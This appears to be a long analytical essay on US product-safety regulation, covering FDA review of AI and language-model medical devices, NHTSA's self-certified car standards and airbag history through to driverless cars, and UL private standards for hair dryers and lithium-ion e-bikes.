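Suppose a company has clearance for software that flags possible bleeding in the brain on CT scans, so that a radiologist looks at those patients first. The company wants to retrain the model on scans from more hospitals. Under its plan, it sets aside 400 scans with confirmed bleeding, which it will never use for training, and releases a new version only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of bleeds found is above 88%. A version that finds 364 of the 400 (91%) passes, because the lower end is about 88.2%. If a version finds only 360 (90%), the lower end is about 87.1%, so it fails and hospitals keep the old version. The plan would also need a similar limit on false alarms, and probably separate checks for each make of scanner.

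The plan covers only the changes it describes. If the company wants the software to read children's scans, or to rule out bleeding so that no radiologist needs to look, it will probably have to apply again. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

A badly written plan could repeat the problem with the hip. If each version only had to score within one percentage point of the last, performance could fall ten points over ten updates without breaking the rule, so the limit should stay tied to a fixed figure. The company could also overstate the software's performance without quite meaning to. If it tries 20 versions on the same 400 scans and releases the best one, part of that version's score will be luck. Congress did block one form of drift by requiring any other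 company that uses the software as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorized, not with one changed later under the plan.

### Devices built on language models

In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that talks to adults with type 2 diabetes about their insulin. The doctor sets the treatment plan. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA's clearance letter (2025) puts the app in Class II, under a regulation originally meant for lung-function calculations, "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator". According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device*, the predicate was an insulin calculator that could not hold a conversation.

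Oddly, a health department spokesperson has since told MedTech Dive that the FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but none "generative AI-enabled". The disagreement may be about definitions. In a paper for its advisers, the FDA reserved the term for devices in which generative AI is "integral", and the agency may not count a model that only handles the conversation with patients. But patients will rely on the model's output, so that output matters to safety.

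The FDA has no settled policy for devices that depend more heavily on generative AI. It consulted its digital health advisers in November 2024 and again, on mental health, in November 2025. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions. On the accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance and does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it discusses. The FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

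In the paper, the FDA proposes to place each function on a grid. One axis runs from giving information to acting without supervision, and the other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. A device higher on the grid would need more evidence. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high-risk, even though both only involve giving advice.

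The FDA accepts that nobody can test every conversation, so it would borrow from how medicine examines doctors, who qualify without facing every possible patient. A device would first take a set of benchmark tests. These could check whether it recognizes emergencies, calculates doses correctly and gives the same answer to a reworded question. The maker would then test it under more realistic conditions, for instance by running it silently alongside normal care. Only some devices would need a full prospective study. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, finds most of this familiar but points out that the agency does not discuss how makers should work out the design requirements that would determine a passing score. The bicycle helmet rule would be similarly incomplete if it described the anvil but left out the 300 g limit.

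The most important question is whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications for companies, strongly favors the trade, because a study before sale examines one fixed version while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the device center has suggested such trades before but has been reluctant to make them. The record of unfinished follow-up studies for drugs is a good reason for that reluctance. Still, monitoring may work better for software than for drugs or implants, since the maker can log every output and withdraw a bad version in a day. In a similar trade, a pilot program called TEMPO already exempts selected digital health devices from premarket authorization requirements while their makers collect data. MedTech Dive reports that one participant provides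 cognitive behavioral therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

Many of these devices will run on a model that another company built and may update without the device maker's consent. The FDA has suggested a voluntary file in which the model's developer would describe the model to the agency in confidence. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would not authorize the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its finished product was safe and effective.

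### What depends on intended use

Under the statute, a product is generally a medical device if its maker *intends* it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to otherwise affect the body. The FDA infers intent mostly from what the maker claims on labels and in advertising, and from how the product works. The same language model can therefore be part of a regulated device when one company sells it to sort emergency patients, and outside the FDA's authority when another sells it as a general assistant, even if people ask both about chest pain. Commercial chatbots are currently outside that authority. At the 2025 meeting, according to MedTech Dive, a researcher cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users had used one for mental health.

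Intended use determines whether the FDA has jurisdiction, which older device can serve as a predicate, which patients belong in the test, and which mistakes are dangerous. IDx-DR's maker could test on only 900 patients because the software answered one question about one disease in a known group of people. The brain-scan company could write a change plan because everyone agreed on what the software was for. Even the proposed benchmarks for generative AI include a test of whether a device stays within its scope when a user tries to get it to do something else. An insulin app that interprets a chest X-ray on request would fail that test, but a general-purpose model would not, because its developer has set no such boundary.

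AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reaches a similar view. The institute, which favors stronger regulation, argues that FDA-style review best suits particular applications, where someone can check whether the product is safe and works. It doubts that testers could identify all the possible harms of the underlying model in advance, and suggests that financial regulators' handling of systemic risk may be a better guide for models. It would at least require developers to document their models and training data, since the people who evaluate applications need that information.

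## Motor vehicles: standards that makers certify themselves

Congress decided sixty years ago that carmakers should certify their own cars instead of waiting for federal approval the way drug companies must. It had human drivers in mind, and federal officials are now trying to adapt the system to cars that drive themselves.

### The 1966 Act and its three tests

Until the mid-1960s, carmakers largely decided for themselves how safe their cars should be. In 1965 Ralph Nader, a lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused them of neglecting known dangers, most famously in the Chevrolet Corvair. General Motors sent private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologize before a Senate subcommittee. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966. He said that over the Labor Day weekend, 29 American soldiers had died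 in Vietnam and 614 Americans had died in car accidents.

Supporters of the Act put much of their hope in softening what engineers called the second collision, when the driver hits the steering column a moment after the car hits a tree. Judge Peck (1972), in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, described the aim as making sure that "when the car stops dead, the passengers don't." Careful driving might prevent the crash itself, but engineers can soften the second collision no matter who is driving.

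The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes the standards. Each standard must meet three requirements, now in the U.S. Code's *Standards and Compliance* (2011), and the *Chrysler* ruling explains much of what they mean in practice.

A standard is *practicable* if the industry can meet it at a bearable cost, even if the technology isn't ready yet. In the *Chrysler* case, carmakers argued that NHTSA could require only devices they could already install. The court disagreed, because under that rule the agency would have to wait for makers to improve safety voluntarily, as the country had done before 1966. NHTSA can't demand the impossible or drive a company out of business, but it can make companies spend more on safety research than they otherwise would.

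The *need for safety* leaves more to the agency's judgment. The carmakers told the same court that seat belts protected people better than airbags, but the judges left the choice between them to NHTSA. The evidence suggested that belts were better in rollovers and multiple impacts, while airbags spread the force over more of the body and worked for people who forgot to buckle up.

Because makers certify their own cars, Peck read *objective terms* strictly. A test must give identical results when repeated under the same conditions, and a car must pass or fail based on instrument readings rather than people's opinions.

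### Certification, spot checks and recalls

The maker certifies each car with a permanent label, usually on the driver's door frame. It doesn't have to run the government's crash test first, and may rely on computer models or cheaper tests. But it must not certify a car if reasonable care would have shown that the car doesn't comply. NHTSA buys some new cars from dealers and pays laboratories to test them against particular standards. It can afford to test only a small share of the cars on sale each year, so it accepts most certifications without testing them.

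If a car doesn't meet a standard, the maker must notify NHTSA and the owners and offer a free remedy, and it may have to pay a penalty. The maker must also recall a car that meets every standard but has a safety defect. NHTSA can order a recall if the maker refuses, though makers start most recalls themselves.

Airbags made by the Japanese company Takata show why Congress needed both standards and recalls. They inflated properly when the cars were new, so a crash test of a new car would not have revealed the defect. Over the years, heat and humidity damaged the propellant in some of them, until the inflators exploded and sprayed metal at drivers and passengers. At least 28 people died in the United States, and carmakers recalled about 67 million inflators.

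### Standard 208 and the test dummy

The longest fight was over Standard 208, on protecting people in a crash. The first version, from 1967, required only seat belts, and most people didn't wear them. According to the evidence in *Chrysler*, only 20 to 30% of people used lap belts, and 1 to 5% used the combined lap and shoulder belt. Yet belts worked very well. In a Swedish study of more than 28,000 accidents, nobody wearing a combined belt had died in a crash below 60 miles per hour.

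In 1969 NHTSA proposed "passive" protection, which works even if the occupant does nothing. In practice this meant airbags. By 1971 the agency had settled on a performance standard that would take full effect in August 1975. A car carrying instrumented dummies would hit a barrier at 30 miles per hour, and the forces on the dummies would have to stay within set limits. The standard also included side-impact and rollover tests. Chrysler, Ford, Jeep, American Motors and the importers challenged the standard in court.

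They lost the argument about practicability but won the one about the test dummy. NHTSA had taken the dummy's specification from an engineering society, whose committee said that it had written the document for research and that others should use it only as a guide. The specification allowed the neck to be stiff or floppy, which changed the forces on the head. It also allowed quite different chests and did not specify the construction of the head, where the measuring instrument sat, in enough detail. The same car could therefore pass with one dummy and fail with another.

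NHTSA more or less admitted this. It promised a better specification later, and said it wouldn't penalize a maker whose results differed from the agency's because of the dummies. Peck called the promise "illusory", since agency officials would have to decide what had caused the difference, the kind of judgment Congress had ruled out. The court struck down the dummy specification and told NHTSA to delay the passive requirement until makers had had reasonable time with a new one. It also told the agency to reconsider the effect on convertibles, because they could hardly keep a dummy's arms inside during a rollover.

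Judge Miller, who dissented in part, thought the ruling would postpone a lifesaving device indefinitely. Miller took "objective" to mean only "measurable", and thought the government could make the industry help develop the test as well as the device. Miller was right about the delay, but Peck's position seems fairer to a company that certifies itself, because the company doesn't really know what it is certifying if the result can depend on the dummy's neck.

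After the ruling, NHTSA told Senator Warren Magnuson in a letter that the dummy had become its main work on the standard. In 1973 it adopted a new dummy, specified in detailed drawings. Makers could choose any way to protect the dummy because the car had to meet a performance standard, but that standard depended on a design standard that fixed how the dummy was built.

### Repeal, and the Supreme Court

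For 1974 models, NHTSA had also allowed a cheaper option, an interlock that stopped the car from starting until people in the front seats buckled up. Most makers chose it. Drivers hated it, and that same year Congress barred the agency from requiring or even accepting it.

The passive-restraint requirement then changed with nearly every new secretary of transportation. In 1976 William Coleman suspended it, expecting public resistance, and proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. Brock Adams restored it in 1977, starting with large cars for 1982. Andrew Lewis reopened the question in February 1981, when the car industry was in trouble, and NHTSA repealed the requirement later that year. Justice White (1983) counted about 60 rulemaking notices in all in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*.

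NHTSA still believed that airbags worked. But it had expected makers to put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic seat belts in the rest, and makers now planned automatic belts for about 99%. Owners could easily and permanently detach most of these belts. The agency doubted that people would use them much more than ordinary belts, and saw little reason to impose a cost of around $1 billion.

Insurance companies sued, and all nine justices agreed that the repeal was unlawful because NHTSA had not discussed requiring airbags at all, the obvious answer if detachable belts were the problem. Five justices also thought that the agency had dismissed the belts too quickly. They reasoned that a driver has to act to detach an automatic belt, and that although it then stays detached, a driver who reconnects it is protected on every later trip without doing anything more, so inertia might favor safety.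 The other four justices found NHTSA's explanation on this point adequate.

In *State Farm*, the Court held that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for removing a safety standard, just as it must for adopting one. NHTSA could still have withdrawn the standard with better reasons. The requirement protects a safety floor from quick political shifts, but it also makes a bad standard harder to remove.

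In 1984 Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new version of the standard. According to a timeline from LSU Law, it required automatic belts or airbags in all cars after 1989, unless states covering two-thirds of the population passed belt laws. The 1984 standard followed nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief. The Supreme Court later held in *Geier* that the mix of options in this version blocked some lawsuits by injured drivers, and limited that ruling in *Williamson*. In 1991 Congress ended the choice between belts and airbags by directing the department to amend Standard 208 to require airbags. Every new passenger car had to have them from September 1997, 28 years after the first proposal.

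### A score for head injury

Standard 208 now limits several forces on the dummy. The best-known limit uses the head injury criterion, a score that combines how sharply the head slows down and for how long. An instrument in the dummy's head records acceleration throughout the crash. For a given interval, the formula raises the average acceleration to the power 2.5 and multiplies the result by the interval's length in seconds. The score is the highest value for any interval up to 15 milliseconds.

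If the acceleration is constant, the score is *a*^2.5 × *t*, where *a* is in multiples of gravity (g) and *t* is in seconds. At 60 g for 15 milliseconds the score is 418, and at 80 g it is 859. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 571.208* (2016) sets the limit at 700 for a dummy the size of an average man, so the first car passes and the second fails. A constant 74 g for 15 milliseconds would score almost exactly the limit. Because of the power of 2.5, acceleration affects the score more than duration does. A third more acceleration roughly doubles the score, while a third more time raises it by only a third.

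At a score of 700, an average-sized man still has about a 5% risk of severe injury, according to *Guidelines for Rating Injury Measures* (2008) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. The formula also ignores how fast the head rotates, which matters for brain injury, so a test can give consistent results and still miss part of the danger.

### Airbags that killed children

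The carmakers in the *Chrysler* case had also complained that the dummy predicted human injuries poorly, a problem that turned out to be deadlier than its inconsistency. The judges didn't rule on that complaint because they had already rejected the dummy for being inconsistent.

For years the main test required a vehicle to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-per-hour crash. An airbag has to inflate very fast and hard to do that. A small child who had slid forward, or a baby in a rear-facing seat, could be inches from the bag when it inflated. By NHTSA's estimate, airbags killed more than 290 people from 1990 to 2008 in low-speed crashes that the victims would probably have survived otherwise. Most of the passengers killed were children.

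Engineers had known about the danger. Peck noted in his 1972 opinion that one airbag supplier expected to solve the problem of a child standing near the dashboard "in the near future". But the standard didn't require a test for that danger, and a company that certifies its own cars has a strong reason to design for the dummy in the test.

In 1997 NHTSA let makers use an easier test, which allowed gentler airbags, and in 1998 Congress ordered a permanent solution. In the resulting rule, NHTSA added dummies of several sizes, including ones representing small women and children, and set new limits for them. The airbag program still saved far more people than it killed. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives from 1987 to 2017. But makers could have installed gentler bags earlier if the agency had tested with smaller dummies from the start.

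### How many lives the standards saved

*Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies* (Kahane, 2015) gives the standard estimate of how many deaths these technologies have prevented, based on NHTSA's own evaluations. For example, if a technology prevents 20% of deaths in a certain type of crash, and 800 people died in such crashes in cars that had it, then about 1,000 would have died without it, so it saved about 200. Kahane applied this calculation to many technologies, using a national record of fatal crashes. According to the Federal Register (2015), the total for 1960 to 2012 was 613,501 lives saved.

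A later update covers 1968 to 2019. In the press release *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, NHTSA credited its standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths. This overstates the effect of regulation, because the total includes lives saved by equipment that makers installed voluntarily. The yearly figures in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) add up to about 552,000 lives saved attributed to the standards and 309,000 attributed to voluntary adoption.

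Even this division is uncertain. A company may install a device "voluntarily" because it expects a rule, and a device that NHTSA required might have spread anyway as it became cheaper. The benefits of seat belts are also hard to attribute, because the estimates grew as more people wore belts, in large part because of state belt laws.

Simons and colleagues put the costs at a little over $1 trillion in 2019 dollars, including the extra fuel that heavier cars burn, against benefits of $17.3 trillion. Most of those benefits come from the value placed on life itself, about $11.3 million for each death prevented. If you count only economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages, the benefits fall to $3.7 trillion, still more than three times the costs.

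All of these estimates assume that people drive the same way in a safer car. Sam Peltzman, who had criticized the 1962 drug law, challenged that assumption in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He used the pattern of deaths from 1947 to 1965 to predict what would have happened without the standards, and found that deaths from 1966 to 1972 were about as high as predicted. He explained this by arguing that protected drivers took more risks. Some of the data suggested fewer deaths among people in cars but more among pedestrians, as one would expect if drivers responded to the added safety by going faster.

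Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, replied that Peltzman's method didn't properly separate vehicles subject to the standards from those that weren't. In 1981 Robertson compared the two groups directly and estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths from 1975 to 1978. In a 2003 paper on state seat-belt laws, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that higher belt use reduced deaths, though by less than official estimates implied. They found no significant sign that it endangered people outside the car.

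Drivers may well compensate a little, especially for changes they can feel, such as better brakes. But they are unlikely to cancel out the whole benefit of a stronger door or a collapsing steering column, which most of them never think about. The agency's totals are probably too high, but the lives saved probably still number in the hundreds of thousands.

### From standards to recalls

NHTSA became much less ambitious after its first decade. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw, a law professor, and David Harfst, a lawyer, argue that it retreated from writing standards that forced new technology and turned to recalls instead. They put much of the blame on the courts. To defend a standard, the agency had to justify its evidence, test and predictions, as it had failed to do in *Chrysler*, whereas it could often defend a recall by showing little more than a significant number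 of failures in a part that mattered for safety.

Recalls are also easier to support politically than standards, because a recall involves an identifiable company at fault and a broken part, while a standard raises the price of every car to protect people who can't be identified in advance. But most crashes don't result from defects, so fixing defects can prevent only a small share of deaths. Many owners also never bring in their recalled cars for repair. At a workshop in November 2026, NHTSA was still looking for ways to speed up recalls and get more cars repaired, according to The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

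The retreat was not complete, since NHTSA later required electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid and has saved many lives. But Congress had ordered the agency to act on rollovers, and many new cars already had the system. In a 2017 article, Mashaw and Harfst described this as typical of the newer rules, which mostly extended proven technology to the cars that still lacked it.

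### Cars without drivers

No federal standard measures how well a car drives. That made sense in 1966, when states licensed human drivers and NHTSA regulated the vehicle, but it has odd results now that cars can drive themselves. A company can add cameras and a computer to an ordinary car and send it out with nobody in it, and the car still meets the federal standards because it has pedals and mirrors, while a car without pedals violates them even if it drives well.

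The brake standard, in force since 1995, requires a foot pedal. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping that requirement for cars that have no manual controls, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). These cars would still have to stop within the same distance, but testers would start measuring when the computer sends the command rather than when a driver presses the pedal. The proposal leaves the required result almost unchanged but has to remove the description of the equipment. In October the agency proposed similar changes to the rules for lights, including those for manual turn-signal controls.

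Until NHTSA finishes such changes, a company needs an exemption. On July 30, 2026, Zoox, which makes a robotaxi with no steering wheel, got the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi. The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, mirrors and brakes, and lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) highlights a condition under which NHTSA can issue "Operational Authorizations" for Zoox and expand them as the technology matures.

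This is much closer to premarket approval than to self-certification, because officials decide step by step what one company may do. It lets them learn from a small fleet before allowing a large one. Reason's *The Trump Administration Just Named a Front-Runner in the Robotaxi Race* (2026) warns of regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the companies it oversees. If NHTSA builds its future standards around Zoox's technology, competitors with different designs could suffer. The worry is reasonable, though a public standard with an objective test would reduce the risk.

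For everything the standards don't cover, NHTSA relies on crash reports and recalls. In 2021 it ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance. The order depends on companies to report fully, and Cruise, a General Motors company, did not do so after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. It also recalled all 950 of its robotaxis to change the software.

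In a software recall, the maker can update every car over the air, without relying on owners to visit a dealer. But it is harder to tell whether the repair worked. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings that keep drivers attentive while its Autopilot system is steering. By April 2024, after further crashes in updated cars, NHTSA had opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. The agency can check that a replacement bolt holds, but it had no standard for how attentive a Tesla driver should be.

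NHTSA has begun to address driving behavior more directly. On July 8, 2026, it wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other first responders. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) recounts that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was developing requirements for how automated cars behave. NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million project with an industry standards group to gather data for the first national performance standard.

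The three tests of 1966 will also apply to that standard. A human examiner can watch a learner approach a fire engine and judge whether the learner did well, but *Chrysler* seems to rule out that kind of judgment. NHTSA could instead design a repeatable test, with a fire engine, cones and a smoke machine at fixed positions on a track, and measure where the car stops. But companies could train their software on exactly that scene, much as they once built airbags for one size of dummy, so the agency would need to vary the scene without making the result depend on luck.

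Congress could change the system itself. A House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require developers to write a "safety case", a documented argument that the vehicle will operate safely. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, objects that nobody in government would have to verify the safety case and that companies might never have to hand it over, according to Land Line's *Expanding autonomous company wants to skip eight safety rules* (2026). The objection is serious, although the association's members have an interest in keeping human drivers. Self-certification works for a crash test because NHTSA can buy the car and repeat the test. A safety case is an argument, which NHTSA can't repeat and can check only if it sees the document.

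The truckers make a similar complaint about the electronic devices that log their hours. In Land Line's *Cybersecurity concerns fuel OOIDA’s support for Connected Vehicle bill* (2026), they say makers certified these devices against minimal security standards with no outside testing, leaving weaknesses that hackers could exploit. The bill they supported in December would ban connected vehicles from foreign adversaries, regardless of how well the vehicles drive.

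In July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a wider set of changes, including higher limits on exempt vehicles, standards designed for driverless cars, mandatory safety management systems, and a voluntary pilot program that would override state laws. In November, Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* reported that federal regulators still had no clear nationwide safety rules for automated vehicles. More than half the states had their own laws, some strict and some with few protections.

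## Electrical devices: private standards made binding

No general federal law requires a company to have a toaster approved or independently tested before selling it to American households. People often assume otherwise because most toasters carry the mark of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) or a similar laboratory. Exceptions include children's products covered by a federal safety rule, which need outside testing. But for most electrical goods, the minimum safety requirements come from a private standard, which insurers, retailers, local codes and workplace rules make hard to ignore.

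### Insurers and the World's Fair

In 1892 fire insurers considered refusing to cover the Chicago World's Fair. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the organization's authorized history, describes miles of new wiring through buildings faced with cheap jute and plaster, in a city that had burned 21 years earlier. The insurers brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, to inspect the wiring and exhibits. Partly because of his work, they agreed to insure the fair.

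Merrill's employer, an association of Boston fire insurers, had already turned down his request to support a system for testing electrical equipment before it was sold. At the fair he got to know many of the equipment makers, who began asking him how to confirm that their products were safe. Insurers and some of the makers then backed a laboratory of his own. It started above a fire patrol station with two employees and $350 of equipment, and Merrill ran the first test on March 24, 1894, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*.

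Fire insurers were good sponsors for a testing laboratory because they paid when a building burned down, so they would have lost money if the laboratory passed dangerous wiring. Manufacturers now pay for testing by UL Solutions, a publicly traded company. The nonprofit that controls UL Solutions also controls the body that writes UL's standards.

### How a private standard becomes hard to avoid

The National Electrical Code is another private standard that states and cities adopt into law, often with changes. The National Fire Protection Association, a nonprofit, issues a new edition every three years. The Code mostly covers wiring and installed equipment. A local inspector will normally accept a circuit breaker that carries a recognized laboratory's mark and may well reject one that doesn't. Inspectors don't see the lamps that residents plug in later, but large retailers often refuse to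 stock uncertified lamps because they could be sued after a fire.

The rule is stricter in workplaces, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to use electrical equipment that it considers approved, which usually means certified by a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory. The duty falls on the employer, not the manufacturer, so in principle a coffee maker needs certification if it is used in an office but not if it is used at home. Many manufacturers sell to both workplaces and households, so the workplace rule also affects what households buy.

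OSHA checks the laboratory that tests a coffee maker, rather than testing the coffee maker itself. *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, an OSHA regulation, defines such a laboratory as an organization that "tests for safety, and lists or labels or accepts, equipment or materials". The laboratory must have suitable staff, instruments and written procedures for each type of product. It must also be independent of the companies that make, sell or use what it tests, and have a fair way of handling complaints.

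A laboratory applies for recognition for particular sites and test standards, so permission to certify kitchen appliances doesn't extend to forklifts. OSHA reviews the application, normally inspects the laboratory, and publishes a preliminary finding for comment before it decides. It keeps checking laboratories after recognizing them. *California Lab Approved as NRTL* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2017) reports that OSHA recognized a laboratory in Sunnyvale, and *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (ISHN, 2008) reports that it revoked another laboratory's recognition.

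A company that wants to certify a coffee grinder sends samples and a parts list to a laboratory. Engineers there might jam the motor to see whether it overheats, check whether the case can give someone a shock, and hold a flame to the plastic. If the grinder passes, the laboratory records exactly how it is built and allows the company to use the mark. Inspectors then visit the factory without warning, often several times a year, and compare the grinders on the line with that record. If the company has switched to a cheaper power cord, the laboratory can stop it from using the mark.

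The factory visits matter because a company chooses the samples it sends, and could send unusually good ones. NHTSA deals with the same problem by buying its test cars from dealers. The company pays for the tests and the visits and can switch to a competing laboratory, which gives laboratories some reason to be lenient. But a lenient laboratory risks damaging its reputation and losing OSHA's recognition.

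### What the Commission adds

The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and let it write mandatory standards. Since 1981, the agency has had to defer to voluntary standards that are adequate and widely followed. Before issuing its own standard, it must also find that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs and that no less burdensome requirement would reduce the risk enough. For most electrical products, the safety floor is therefore a standard agreed on by a private committee.

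The Commission has more power once a product is on sale. A company that learns its product may contain a dangerous defect must report it within 24 hours, though it can usually take up to ten working days to investigate if it isn't sure. The agency is small for the thousands of types of product it oversees, and it relies on these reports, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions*. Staff negotiate most recalls with the company. If the company refuses and the product presents a "substantial product hazard", the Commission can order it to offer a repair, a replacement or a refund, according to CPSC's *Hand Supported Hair Dryers*.

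### Hair dryers

A hair dryer blows air across bare, electrified wires. If it falls into a bathtub while plugged in, current can pass through the water and the person in it, even if the dryer is switched off. UL's standard at first relied on warnings, and from March 1980 it required a picture on every dryer's cord warning against use in the bath. By 1991 the standard required protection whether the dryer was on or off. Makers met this requirement with a device in the plug that detects stray current and cuts the power in a fraction of a second.

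CPSC's *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011) counts the reported deaths from dryers touching water:

| Period | Immersion protection in UL's standard | Reported electrocutions | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1986 | None | 110 | 15.7 |
| 1987–1990 | When switched off (from October 1987) | 39 | 9.75 |
| 1991–1997 | When switched on or off | 12 | 1.7 |
| 1998–2007 | When switched on or off, with most older dryers out of use | 3 | 0.3 |

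The average number of deaths per year fell by 98%. The standard may not account for the whole drop, since builders were also putting protected outlets in more bathrooms during these years. But deaths fell after each tightening of the standard, and fell further as people threw out their old dryers, as you would expect if the plugs were responsible.

Much of this private standard came from government research. According to CPSC, its staff studied the behavior of small children and estimated that protection only in the "off" position would leave about eight deaths a year among children under 10. They recommended that UL require protection in both positions. The agency's research also showed that a circuit interrupter could be made small enough for a hair dryer, and a leading manufacturer developed the idea further.

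The federal rule came 20 years after UL's final requirement. In 2008 Congress had given the Commission a quicker way to regulate, by declaring that a product without a certain safety feature was a substantial product hazard. The Commission first had to find that people could readily see whether the feature was there, that a voluntary standard covered it and had reduced injuries, and that most products already complied. Hair dryers fitted these conditions well, since the protective plug is a large block that a customs officer can spot, and the Commission estimated that more than 95% of the roughly 23 million dryers sold each year met the standard.

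The 2011 rule therefore targeted the last few percent of dryers, which were still unprotected. The rule made it easier to stop them at the border and to recall those already sold. It did not require makers to test their dryers or certify them to the government, as the Commission confirmed when a commenter asked. This shortcut saves time and money, but the Commission can use it only after most of an industry has accepted the standard.

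### Scooters and e-bikes

Hoverboards, the self-balancing scooters that became popular in 2015, had no such standard when they arrived, and by the end of that year they were catching fire. In a process called thermal runaway, a lithium-ion cell that overheats can start a reaction that produces more heat, ignites the liquid inside and spreads to neighboring cells. A well-designed battery has a circuit that disconnects the cells when their voltage, current or temperature leaves the safe range, but many early hoverboards had poor cells and inadequate temperature limits.

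UL published its first hoverboard standard in November 2016, about a year after the fires began, and one for e-bikes in January 2020, but fires continued. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Lithium-Ion Batteries Used in Micromobility Products* (2026), a proposed federal rule, counts 227 incidents with batteries in e-bikes, scooters and similar devices from 2019 to 2023, in which 39 people died and 181 were injured. More than half the incidents happened while the device was charging. People often charge these devices indoors, sometimes overnight, so a battery fire can fill a home with smoke before anyone wakes up.

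Many makers ignored the standards. In a 2023 survey of physical stores, only 10 of 93 e-bikes carried a recognized laboratory's mark, compared with 17 of 19 devices in a group that included hoverboards and electric skateboards. A missing mark doesn't prove that a bike would fail, and the survey left out online sellers. The number and size of suppliers probably explain much of the contrast with hair dryers. Three suppliers accounted for about 92% of hair dryer sales in 2007, so a few companies could bring nearly the whole market into compliance. The agency found 179 firms supplying e-bikes, most of them importers of bikes made in China, and small importers accounted for most of the sales.

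The standards also had gaps. Typical lithium-ion cells can safely reach about 60°C while they power a motor, but only about 45°C while they charge. A rider who drains the battery on a steep hill and plugs it in immediately may therefore be charging cells that were safe during the ride but are too hot to charge. UL's e-bike standard had no test for this. Under the proposed rule, testers would try to charge a battery immediately after draining it, and the battery would have to refuse the charge if its cells were above their limit. The rule would also require cases that people can't open with ordinary household tools, and protection against chargers that connect the battery backwards.

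The rule may not be worth its cost. Bailey, Row and Kramer (2025), economists at the Commission, put the benefits at about $73 million a year and the costs at about $147 million in *Safety Standard for Lithium-Ion Batteries Used in Micromobility Products*. They thought their count of fires was probably too low, partly because fire records have no category for lithium-ion batteries. If e-bikes without compliant batteries turned out to be as deadly as scooters without them, the benefits would be about $508 million. The rule would break even if the e-bikes were only 15% as deadly. Whether it is worth its cost therefore depends on the death rate for these e-bikes, which nobody has measured well because the product is so new.

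Some local governments have made voluntary standards binding without waiting for a federal rule. Since September 2023, New York City, one of the largest markets for e-bikes and e-scooters, has required those sold there to be certified to UL's standards.

### Where private standards fall short

Private committees know a great deal about how products fail. The tests in UL's e-bike standard include a steel ball dropped about 1.3 meters onto the battery case, a splash of water, and 500 bends of any wire that moves in use. The committees can also work faster than the government. UL had a hoverboard standard within about a year, while the Commission was still proposing a mandatory one a decade later. In the meantime, the Commission negotiated recalls and sent two letters urging companies to meet the private standards.

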